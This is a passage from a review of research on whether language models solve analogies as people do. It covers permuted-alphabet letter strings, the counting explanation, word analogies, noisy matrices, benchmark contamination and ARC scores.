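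Models and children had similar difficulties but made different mistakes. When a model chose a wrong option, it was seldom the one most children chose, and models agreed with each other much more than with the children. *ADAGE* (2026), a test that uses proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, found that models that missed the same item tended to choose the same wrong answer. These results weaken Webb and colleagues' inference that shared patterns of difficulty are a sign of human-like reasoning. But in Johnson and colleagues' data, the errors of GPT-4o and Gemini did somewhat resemble those of adults. This finding is tentative because only four adults solved each problem, but it suggests that the best models may differ from children mainly in the ways adults do.

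### Word analogies without answer options

Multiple-choice questions limit how much people's and models' answers can differ. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete 846 word analogies without answer options. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study, and had 390 people rate a large sample of both on a seven-point scale.

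Raters slightly preferred the models' answers, by up to 0.18 points on average. The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers to each problem, and two of the models then did slightly worse than people. The models had scored higher overall because people gave more weak answers. People's most common answer made up 64% of responses, compared with 85% for the models, although part of that gap comes from a setting that stopped the open models from choosing unlikely words.

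The answers also differed in content. Liu and colleagues averaged the word vectors of all the answers to each problem and measured how similar the averages were. The similarity was 0.90 between two random halves of the human answers, but 0.78 to 0.83 between people and models. Some of the differences arose because people and models read the relation differently. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", people tended to say "author" and models "subject". Both answers are reasonable, since a person both writes a diary and is its subject.

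Answers that fit the formula B − A + C better got higher ratings, but answers more similar to the third word did not. This does not show that the models do this arithmetic internally, because a formula can describe good answers without describing how they are produced. When Liu and colleagues used word vectors from inside four of the models, fit to the formula predicted the ratings much less well than it did with ordinary word vectors.

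The answer format also affects a model's internal activity. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models on relations such as "opposite of" in different languages, both with and without answer options. The internal activity that most affected the answer differed more between answer formats than between relations.

### Carrying a relation over to a new pair

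To solve a word analogy, a model has to identify the relation in the first pair and then apply it to the third word. Lee and colleagues looked for the step at which models fail, using problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They kept only problems where the model knew both authors when asked directly, so that a wrong answer was not due to missing knowledge. They also dropped any that the model could solve without the first pair, or with "Jane Austen" missing, so that a right answer had to depend on the first pair.

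Lee and colleagues fed the model's internal activity at particular words into a second prompt, which led the model to describe what that activity represented. The activity represented facts about the author and the book whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. It represented the relation "author of" much less often before wrong answers, which suggests that many failures begin with the relation.

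They then tried to repair the wrong answers, first by replacing the opening pair with another pair that had the same relation and had led to a correct answer elsewhere. If that failed, they used activation patching, a method that copies internal activity from one place to another to see what effect this has. They copied the activity at the second name ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which links the two pairs.

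| Wrong answers repaired (%) | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| By patching, of those left | 25.9 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
| In total | 49.8 | 61.9 | 55.3 |

A solver that understands the relation "author of" should do equally well with any familiar book and author as the example, but these models' performance often varied with the example. The patching result suggests that in other cases the model had identified the relation but had not applied it to the new pair. Lee and colleagues regard this as a difference from people, who mostly have trouble finding the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have found it.

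The repair figures are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model. They also used only three relations (author, composer and official language). The comparison with people is weaker still, because it relies on earlier research into how people transfer solutions between problems, and Lee and colleagues did not test people on the same word analogies.

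### What would count against this view

One objection to the middle position is that it is hard to refute. If a model scores as well as people, supporters of the position can say the model draws analogies. If the model then fails on an altered version, they can say it draws them differently from people. But any two solvers, including two groups of people, will differ somewhere if researchers try enough versions. Musker and colleagues also ran their first experiment online, and those participants scored 10 to 20 points lower than the Brown students on almost every version. Nobody took this as evidence that the two groups reason by different processes.

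Musker and colleagues accept that part of the dispute is about definition, namely whether a system must work as people do to count as "competent". But the view also includes two factual claims, and evidence could count against either.

If models' scores collapsed once association could no longer help, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that they draw analogies. Johnson and colleagues' test could have shown such a collapse, but it did not for the best models.

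The claim that models draw analogies differently from people needs a standard for how much difference is enough. A sensible standard, drawn from Liu and colleagues' comparison, is that a model should differ from people more than people differ from one another. A model that handled scrambled rows and unrelated words as well as people do, and that chose the same wrong answers as adults about as often as other adults do, would be evidence against the claim. Musker and colleagues expect newer models to come closer to people. Donvito and Lieto would also compare how long people and models take on different problems.

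Even if models gave the same answers as people, they might reach them by a different process, because they learn from human writing. The claim that the process differs therefore depends partly on experiments like Lee and colleagues'. If people who had correctly named the relation between *Persuasion* and Jane Austen also often failed to apply it to *1984*, that difference between people and models would disappear.

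## Does counting explain the failures on changed alphabets?

The two sides' first disagreement is about why GPT-4 does badly with a permuted alphabet. Webb and colleagues argued in *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025 that the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new list, which requires precise counting, and that language models count badly. If they are right, the failures are weak evidence about GPT-4's ability to reason by analogy, and it should do much better once something else does the counting.

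### GPT-4 with and without code

To test this, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that can write and run code. The problems used Hodel and West's alphabet, which begins x y l k w b, and had no added generalizations. Ninety-nine people solved problems with an interval of 1, and another 97 solved problems with an interval of 2.

| Version of GPT-4 | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 21.7% correct, far below people |
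| Writes out its reasoning first | Better, but still clearly below people |
| Can write and run code | No detectable difference from people (P = 0.92) |
| Same code version, instructed not to run code | 22.5% correct |

The P value means that if people and the code version were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear 92% of the time. The last row shows that running code caused the improvement, since the same system without code execution did no better than ordinary GPT-4. The prompt did not suggest using code or mention positions or intervals.

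*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* gives the human average at interval 2 as 51.5%, so matching people on these problems was a fairly modest achievement. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Webb and colleagues gave the code version 60 problems at each interval, and it solved 40 at interval 1 and 30 at interval 2. With 120 problems, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

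### One problem in letters and in numbers

The preprint includes GPT-4's full response to one interval-2 problem, in which q a h v changes to q a h m and the target is k w b f. GPT-4's code numbered the alphabet from 0, as programmers usually do.

| | Letters | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Source | q a h v → q a h m | 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17 |
| Target | k w b f → k w b t | 3 4 5 6 → 3 4 5 8 |

GPT-4 used code to find the positions in the source. It then identified an increase of two in the last number and wrote more code to make the same change to the target.

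Lewis and Mitchell deny that a solver needs these numbers. In one of their examples, b f z t changes to b f z n, and the target is p d i c. The solver can see that n comes right after t in the list, and then only has to find the letter right after c, which is s. The solver doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter. They add that calculating with positions goes against the purpose of letter-string problems, because Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of them.

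Their objection is strongest at interval 1. At interval 2, the solver has to move two places along the list, which is a simple form of counting. Millière and Rathkopf discuss this dispute in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). They point out that people also have to keep track of these steps, but can look back at the printed alphabet. In the preprint, both people and GPT-4 did worse at interval 2 than at interval 1.

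But counting past the neighbouring letter is not the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also did badly at interval 1. Half of the problems had that interval, and GPT-4 solved 21.7% of all the problems, so it can't have solved more than about 43% of those at interval 1, even if it failed every problem at interval 2.

The failures on symbol alphabets are also hard to explain by counting. The models did worst on these alphabets, although finding a position among 10 or 15 symbols should be easier than among 26 letters. Webb and colleagues did not test the code version on symbols.

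### Is translating the problem itself an analogy?

The main weakness of the code experiment is that code removes two difficulties at once. It does the counting and replaces an unfamiliar order with whole numbers, perhaps the most familiar sequence there is. The critics think GPT-4 handles relations well in familiar sequences and poorly in others, so they too would expect it to solve 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

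The experiment is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 only recites answers. A system that only recited answers could not work out the rule in a newly shuffled alphabet, write code to apply it, and explain the result correctly.

Webb and colleagues anticipate the objection that code turns the problem into a familiar one, and reply that people do the same thing. Gestalt psychologists emphasized that people often solve a hard problem by representing it differently, and the basic use of analogy is to understand something unfamiliar by mapping it onto something familiar. GPT-4 received only the unfamiliar problem and produced the translation itself.

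This is a good argument about GPT-4 and its code tool taken together, but it is less convincing as evidence that GPT-4 saw a likeness between the alphabet and the numbers. GPT-4 may simply have applied a standard routine, since looking up an item's position in a list is one of the most common operations in programming and the prompt presented the alphabet as a list.

Stevenson and colleagues object that children solve these problems very differently, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the method. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a solution unlike the human one cannot show real competence. They think a method should be judged by how general it is, and finding positions works for any ordered list. However, this shows competence only in the system that combines GPT-4 with code.

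### Problems that code did not solve

Lewis and Mitchell also point out that code helped less with fixing and sorting sequences. The table shows how many of the ten problems of each kind the code version got wrong in the preprint.

| Transformation | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 0 | 9 |
| Successor | 0 | 1 |
| Predecessor | 2 | 2 |
| Remove a redundant letter | 1 | 1 |
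| Fix the sequence | 10 | 10 |
| Sort | 7 | 7 |

Lewis and Mitchell suggest that translating letters into numbers is less useful for fixing and sorting, but numbers should make an error in a sequence easier to see. For example, suppose x y t k w changes to x y l k w. If each letter is replaced by its position in the changed alphabet, counting from 1, this becomes 1 2 9 4 5 → 1 2 3 4 5. If the target is j r q s h, or 11 12 13 25 15, the 25 is out of place, and replacing it with 14 gives the answer, j r q a h.

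GPT-4 more likely applied a different rule. According to Lewis and Mitchell, its code typically calculated the difference between the two source strings and applied it to the target. In this example the third number falls by six, so the same change would turn the target into 11 12 7 25 15, or j r f s h, which is still out of order. This rule fits the source, and some of Lewis and Mitchell's human participants used a similar one. Of the 20 wrong answers the code version gave to fixing problems, 16 followed some valid alternative rule.

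Counting can't explain those 16 errors, but the errors don't show a clear difference between GPT-4 and people either. Webb and colleagues report that the code version had trouble with roughly the same transformations as people did, with one notable exception, extending a sequence at interval 2.

In those problems, j r q a might become j r q a v, skipping h. GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed the new letter came directly after the old one and did not check with code. It did check on the other problem and got it right. Webb and colleagues conclude that difficulty with counting was still holding GPT-4 back. The critics could reply that extending a sequence nearly always means adding the next item, so GPT-4 may have been following a familiar pattern.

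### Naming a neighbour and naming an interval

To measure the counting problem directly, Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the interval between two letters in the permuted alphabet. For intervals from −2 to 2, it was right 10.8% of the time. Yet in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, GPT-4 almost always named the next or previous letter correctly.

The two results are compatible because the questions test different abilities. The comprehension check gives the model a letter and a relation ("next"), and the model can answer by finding that letter in the list and copying its neighbour. For the interval question, the model has to work out the relation between two given letters. An analogy problem requires both finding a relation and applying it. The checks show that GPT-4 could apply a relation it was given, but the interval result suggests that it had trouble finding one.

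The main dispute is whether that trouble counts as a failure of analogy. Webb and colleagues regard finding the positions as a separate task that supplies the inputs to analogical reasoning. But in a letter-string problem, noticing that w comes right after k is noticing the relation in the source, and Gentner defines analogy by shared relations. A solver who can't find the relation has failed at part of the analogy, even if the cause is poor counting.

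The 10.8% figure is also strangely low. There are only five intervals from −2 to 2, so a solver who knew the range could score 20% by guessing. GPT-4 may not have known the range, but its wrong answers could help explain the failure. In the ordinary alphabet, w comes 12 places after k. If GPT-4 answered 12, it was relying on the familiar order, as the critics claim. If it answered 2 instead of 1, it probably miscounted. The figure may also exaggerate the problem, because a solver can see that w follows k without expressing the relation as a number.

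The difficulty may be better described as finding a position in a list than as counting. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested newer models on lists of up to 20 items. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave the correct number of items 96% of the time, and the 9-billion-parameter version always did. But models still had trouble retrieving an item from a given position. This is evidently a different skill from knowing how long a list is, and letter-string problems depend on it.

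A model can also struggle to find a neighbouring letter in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports testing a Gemma model on problems such as b c d → a c d. After two examples, the model always got the unchanged last letter right, but got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time. This fits Webb and colleagues' view that a model can line up two strings correctly and still fail to find the right letter. The model would also make these errors if it had not worked out how the first letter should change.

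### What makes a demand auxiliary

Webb and colleagues cite Hu and Frank (2024) when they call counting an auxiliary demand. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank distinguish reducing such a demand from making a test easier. An arithmetic test with larger numbers is harder but still tests arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems also requires reading comprehension.

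Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on Webb and colleagues' digit matrices. They had each model produce the answer in one version and compared the probabilities it gave to a set of possible answers in the other. Models did better in the second version, and smaller models generally gained more. The matrices were the same in both, so a small model's low score when producing answers may partly reflect the answer format. But a model can also guess correctly from a set of possible answers, which probably helps weak models most and accounts for some of the difference.

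If counting is also a demand of this kind, it should matter less as models become more capable. But more capable models may also get better at analogy, so rising scores on permuted alphabets would not settle the dispute.

It is harder to say whether finding the next letter is separate from analogical reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. They think counting could explain the gap between people and models on permuted alphabets.

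But their test could also support the critics. To change i j k l into i j k m, GPT-4 needs some way of finding the letter after l. If it uses the same mechanism in a permuted alphabet and that mechanism fails, the failure is in part of its normal method for solving these problems, so the demand is not auxiliary. If it uses a separate mechanism to read the new list, the demand may be auxiliary. Opiełka and colleagues found no representation of "next" in Llama 3.1 70B that was shared across letter strings and other tasks. They caution that differences between the tasks might explain this, but the result raises a third possibility, that the model lacks a general concept of "next".

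If counting was the main obstacle, newer models should do well on permuted alphabets when they can reason first, because they count much more accurately that way. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models averaged 80.3% on a letter-counting task without written reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning. GPT-5.4 rose from 76.8% to 100%. That task tests letter counting, though, which is not the same as finding positions in a list.

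### Can counting explain the moved blanks?

Webb and colleagues offered the counting explanation only for letter strings. It does not easily extend to the digit matrices with a moved blank, because those problems have no new alphabet to consult and GPT-4 could identify where the blank was.

A broader explanation might be that models have trouble with positions in general. To fill a blank in the middle of a matrix, for example, the solver has to work out which cells share the blank's row and column. But "trouble with positions" could explain almost any failure unless researchers measure it separately.

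### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In the experiments so far, permuted alphabets have combined two difficulties. The order is unfamiliar, and the solver has to find places in a list. Researchers could separate these by changing one at a time. They would have to avoid printing a number next to each letter, since that would replace the unfamiliar order with a familiar one, as the code did.

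The first test could use pairs instead of an alphabet. The prompt would give every letter an arbitrary partner, and the source would replace the last letter with its partner. The solver would have to look up a new relation but not count or follow an order. A comparison set of problems would also print the pairs, but would use a relation that models already know, such as replacing a letter with its capital.

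The second test could match the amount of counting in the ordinary and permuted alphabets by using an interval of 7. Few people know offhand which letter comes seven places after i, so this interval would require counting even in the ordinary alphabet. In a permuted alphabet, it would require the same number of steps through an unfamiliar order.

| Comparison | If counting is the problem | If unfamiliarity is the problem |
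|---|---|---|
| New pairs and familiar pairs | Good scores on both | Lower scores on new pairs |
| Interval of 7 in both alphabets | Similarly low scores | Lower scores in the permuted alphabet |

People would need to take both tests to check that the paired versions were equally hard. Researchers could also test each step of a problem separately and keep only the problems where the model correctly identified the relation in the source and found the right neighbour in the target. Lee and colleagues did something similar with word analogies, keeping only problems where the model knew both authors. If a model still failed many of the remaining problems, it would be having trouble combining the steps.

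Some of Stevenson and colleagues' results already come close to these tests. The models did better when the keyboard signs were in a more familiar order, which suggests that familiarity matters, but a familiar order may also save a model from having to work out positions. Claude 3.5's results are stronger evidence against the counting explanation, because it did worse on analogies in signs than in Latin letters even though it found neighbours about as well in both.

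## Do recent reasoning models still fail on the variants?

Most of the failures on changed alphabets come from models released before 2025 that had to answer immediately, whereas many newer models reason in writing first. A second dispute is whether these newer models still fail or whether the failures are limited to a few older models tested in one way.

The most direct recent evidence is *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, published in November 2026 by Long, Xu and Parhi. They gave five models letter-string problems in a permuted alphabet, without added generalizations. Each model attempted 1,200 problems, 100 for each of the six transformations at each of the two intervals. The table shows the percentage of preferred answers.

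| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.67 | 29.50 |

GPT-5.4 made 5 mistakes in 600 problems at interval 1 and 16 at interval 2. In early 2024, GPT-4 gave the preferred answer on 21.7% of the same kinds of problem when it answered immediately.

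Four of the five models also beat the human average of 51.5% at interval 2. That average comes from Webb and colleagues, whose online participants had at most ten minutes for the whole experiment. Long and colleagues tested no people and used the figure only for context.

The study also did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so it shows their accuracy on the variant but not how much lower that is than usual. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which can't have lost more than about one percentage point at interval 1. But GLM-5.3's 58.67% could be far below its score on the ordinary alphabet or close to it.

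GLM-5.3's score then halved when the interval widened from 1 to 2. The alphabet was equally unfamiliar at both intervals, so the wider spacing must have caused the drop. The model may have trouble counting, or it may be copying runs of neighbouring letters from the alphabet in the prompt at interval 1, which doesn't work at interval 2.

### Fixing a sequence

Fixing a sequence was the hardest transformation for four of the models at interval 1. At interval 2, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3%. But Qwen averaged about 75% on the other five transformations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst at sorting, with 30%.

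In one of these problems, from Hodel and West, the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and continues with j r q a h v g. The string x l w r t changes to x l w f t, and the solver must change t j p h g in the same way. The first string should contain every second letter of this alphabet, but it has r where f belongs. The second string has p where q belongs, in third position instead of fourth, so the answer is t j q h g. A solver who noticed only that the fourth letter became f would answer t j p f g.

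Qwen may therefore have scored 3% because it could not find the misplaced letter, or because it kept applying a different rule that also fits the example, as GPT-4 with code usually did. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the answer key and did not categorize the errors, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-5.4 solved 98% of the fixing problems at interval 1 and at least 93% at interval 2. Its lowest score on any transformation was 93%, for extending a sequence at interval 2. GPT-4 with code had failed almost all of those sequence problems.

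### How much written reasoning contributes

GPT-5.4 has a setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. At interval 1, raising this setting from low to high increased its accuracy from 89.33% to 99.17%, or from 64 wrong answers to five. The average time per problem rose only from 9.1 to 11.4 seconds.

More reasoning does not guarantee a better result. GLM-5.3 took 63.8 seconds per problem at interval 1, the longest of the five models, and was the least accurate. Response times also depend on the company's servers, but a minute on a short puzzle suggests that GLM-5.3 generated a lot of text and still failed. Long and colleagues ran the other four models at their default settings, so the ranking does not compare models given equal amounts of reasoning.

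When asked to reason, GPT-4 still scored clearly below people in Webb and colleagues' experiment, and in Musker and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made Claude 3 Opus do much worse than it did without it. GPT-5.4's high score therefore probably depends on how well it reasons, not just on being given the chance to reason.

Long and colleagues do not say whether the models could run code. Model APIs usually leave code execution off unless the user turns it on, so the models probably worked in text alone. If GPT-5.4 did use code, its score would be weaker evidence of what it can do by itself. But code would not fully explain the score, because GPT-4 with code still did badly at fixing and sorting.

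### Was the alphabet still new to the models?

GPT-5.4's high score is weaker evidence of analogical reasoning if this alphabet was in its training data. Long and colleagues used the test from Webb and colleagues, who had taken the alphabet from Hodel and West. Hodel and West's commentary dates from August 2023, and its May 2024 version prints the alphabet with a solved problem for each transformation and links to code that generates more problems. Long and colleagues report 600 problems at each interval, as in Webb and colleagues' set, so they probably used the same problems. Those problems could easily have been in the training data of a model trained in 2025 or 2026.

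Public test problems do get into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, meaning models not yet tuned as assistants. Each model could keep writing after it answered a test question, and some produced other questions from the same test, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of a programming test and 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 1%, respectively. None of the four reproduced anything from a third test, of competition mathematics. Publishing a test evidently makes leakage possible but far from certain. The study did not include letter-string problems or OpenAI models.

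*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also describes a less obvious problem, in which a test item may be new but its template is so common in the training data that a model can bypass the intended reasoning. A freshly shuffled alphabet would prevent a model from recalling the published answers, but the puzzle would still be familiar if the model had been trained on several papers about letter strings in "fictional" alphabets.

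Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.4 did not simply recall the answers. More reasoning raised its accuracy by ten points, and a memorized answer should require little reasoning. Webb and colleagues also found in 2024 that a new alphabet made little difference to GPT-4 with code, but nobody appears to have repeated that check with GPT-5.4.

The check would be easy to run, since 26 letters can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. Researchers could test a model on the published alphabet, several new ones and the ordinary one. Similar scores on the published and new alphabets would rule out recall as the main explanation, and scores on the ordinary alphabet would show how much accuracy falls when the order changes. Angulo and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for benchmarks in general, in which researchers choose the changes before they see any scores and then report results for both the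 original and changed versions.

### Larger and noisier matrices

The matrix results are older. In I-RAVEN-X, published in October 2025, Camposampiero and colleagues tested two reasoning models from January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. They compared them with GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, which are not reasoning models. Each cell of a matrix contains three numbers, which stand for attributes of a shape, such as its size and colour. The following is one of the standard problems:

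| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 5 5 | 6 5 5 | 4 5 5 |
| 4 3 1 | 3 3 1 | 6 3 1 |
| 6 1 7 | 4 1 7 | ? |

The cells in each row start with 3, 4 and 6 in some order, so the missing cell starts with 3. The other two numbers stay the same along each row, so the answer is 3 1 7. Some problems also include an arithmetic rule, in which one cell in a row is the sum or difference of the others.

The enlarged version has ten cells in each row instead of three, and 1,000 possible values instead of ten. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

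| | Standard matrices | Enlarged matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 82.8 |

The reasoning models lost less accuracy on the larger matrices, even though they had less help. They received one prompt per problem, while GPT-4 and Llama received 21, with separate questions about each number and a majority vote over repeated answers.

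Camposampiero and colleagues report a much larger difference on the arithmetic rules. Accuracy on the numbers that followed these rules fell from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models and from 59.3% to 4.4% for the others. This comparison is probably uneven, because the reasoning models chose from eight options that combined two possible values for each of the three numbers. Random guessing would therefore get half of the arithmetic values right. The other models scored so far below half that they must have had to produce the values themselves. The overall scores are a safer comparison, and on these the reasoning models lead GPT-4 by only four to six points.

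Camposampiero and colleagues then added noise to the enlarged matrices for the reasoning models. They added up to ten irrelevant random numbers to each cell and replaced exact values with probability distributions, so that 917 might become "916 with probability 0.21, 917 with 0.53, 918 with 0.26".

| | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged matrices | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| With ten irrelevant numbers per cell | 69.8 | 77.0 |
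| With uncertain values | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| With both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

Guessing would give 12.5%, so the combination left both models with little ability to solve the problems. But the correct value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could pick the most likely value each time, ignore the irrelevant numbers and solve the matrix as before.

This is a clear failure, but it may not be a failure of analogy. A matrix with ten irrelevant numbers per cell contains 377 numbers before the probabilities are added. People might make many mistakes with it too, but the experiment had no human participants. Some of o3-mini's failures may also come from its 25,000-token reasoning limit. It used about 18,500 tokens on average in the hardest condition, and when a model gave no readable answer, the researchers counted it as choosing the first option. R1 used only about 7,100 tokens, so the limit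 is unlikely to explain its low score.

I-RAVEN-X always leaves the last cell blank, so it doesn't test whether reasoning models can solve matrices with the blank in another position. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiment, moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points.

### New names and misleading forms

Other 2026 studies changed the surface of problems that are not analogies. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) asked models to predict a game's state after several steps, using written rules. Replacing the names in the rules lowered accuracy only slightly across 35 games. Random strings lowered it less than dictionary words, whose usual meanings could conflict with the rules. A model that depended on familiar wording should have done at least as badly with random strings as with dictionary words, so this result favours abstraction.

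*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models on questions written in the style of riddles but with no trick in them. The models looked for a clever answer 49.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. The familiar form evidently still misled most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the questions literally, but each of the other models looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

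*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that disguising logic puzzles and number series lowered accuracy by 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for the reasoning model o4-mini. This is weaker evidence of brittleness, because many of the disguises also make the problems harder. One replaces each number in a series with a 32-character code that looks random. Another lengthens a route with detours that cancel each other out, so the solver has more steps to follow to the same destination.

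The results on games and riddles suggest that recent models have less trouble with unfamiliar names than with problems that misleadingly resemble familiar ones. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, where it was worst at naming the previous letter when only two letters of the alphabet had moved. Hodel and West's alphabet is too scrambled to be mistaken for the ordinary one, so an almost ordinary alphabet might be a harder test for reasoning models.

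### What near-perfect scores do to the brittleness claim

Unless GPT-5.4 had memorized the problems, its results refute the general claim that language models cannot apply a relation such as "next in the list" to a reordered alphabet. They do not contradict Lewis and Mitchell's findings about GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which answered without written reasoning. Nor do they show that recent models in general can apply such relations reliably, since two of the five still failed more than a third of the problems at both intervals.

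Long and colleagues also left out the variants on which earlier models did worst. They used no symbol alphabets, where scores were lowest, and no problems that combined transformations or added generalizations. However, people agree so little on the answers to the hardest combined or generalized problems that a low score would be hard to interpret. Symbol alphabets with simple transformations would be a more useful test because people do well on them.

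The scores support Webb and colleagues' argument that the failures came from a specific difficulty and not from a general inability to reason by analogy. But they don't show that the difficulty was counting. Written reasoning helps a model keep track of places in a list, but it also gives the model a chance to correct itself when it has used the ordinary alphabet by mistake. Lewis and Mitchell had suggested that people do well on the variants because they check and correct their own work in this way.

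### Answers without written reasoning

Webb and colleagues made their original claim about models that answered immediately. GPT-5.4 reasoned even at the low setting, so its results do not test that claim. There is little recent evidence on immediate answers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that two small models could solve most successor problems after seeing two examples, but the problems used the ordinary alphabet.

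Getting models to answer without reasoning first is also becoming harder. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models to give only a final answer. On two mathematics tests, about 43% of the answers were longer than 16 tokens, and roughly two-thirds of those contained a step of reasoning. The researchers then forced direct answers by writing the opening words of each one and stopping the model after 16 more tokens.

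The measured benefit of step-by-step reasoning can depend heavily on the baseline. On one set of mathematics questions, it raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points over its score when it was asked to answer without working, but by 16.0 points over its score when it was forced to answer directly. The first comparison missed most of the benefit because Qwen4-Max had already reasoned in many of its supposedly direct answers, even with its reasoning mode switched off.

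Ariel and colleagues' results matter for how researchers repeat the letter-string experiments, although the study did not test analogies. Lewis and Mitchell's open bracket and Stevenson and colleagues' ten-token limit left little room for reasoning. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give only the answer, which might not stop a newer model from working through the problem first. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so even a very short reply from one of these models may follow lengthy reasoning.

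Researchers could give a model that can still answer directly analogy problems in ordinary and permuted alphabets, with and without written reasoning. If only its direct answers got worse with the permuted alphabet, they would still depend on the familiar order, and reasoning would compensate for this. If neither kind of answer got worse, both would be robust to the permutation.

A model that can reason is the fairer comparison with people, who had time to think, but immediate answers are more relevant to whether analogical reasoning emerges from learning to predict text. Companies train reasoning models further by rewarding correct answers, and they seldom publish the problems they use. GPT-5.4 may have been trained on puzzles much like these. If so, its success would show that a language model can learn to solve them, but not that the ability emerged without such training.

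## Do correct answers rest on the intended rule?

The scores so far count how often a model's final answer matches the key, but a model can reach a right answer by a rule that would fail on the next problem. Suppose a b c d changes to a b c e and the target is i j k d. The successor rule gives i j k e, but so does the rule "replace the last letter with e". Another target, such as i j k l, would tell the two rules apart. The third dispute is about how often models' right answers come from rules that work by accident.

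Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A student may guess the right option without understanding the question, or understand it and copy the answer down wrongly. In their argument about counting, Webb and colleagues claim that performance on permuted alphabets understates competence. Research on grid puzzles suggests that scores can overstate or understate competence, even for the same model.

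### The ARC and ConceptARC puzzles

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the second grid in each pair a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 cells on a side and use ten colours. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, such as basic geometry, a sense of number, and the idea that a scene consists of objects. The solver is also expected to prefer a simple rule built from these ideas to a complicated one that fits equally well.

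People see the grids as pictures, while language models usually receive them as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The digits are only labels for the colors, but a model can also sort them or check which is larger, and the colors have no such order.

ConceptARC is a set of easier puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, making 480 problems in all.

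### How well the newest models do on ARC

ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original, and ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The table shows the best recent scores.

| | Frontier model | Score (%) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | June 2026 |
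| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0 | June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's own memory features | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 | December 2026 |

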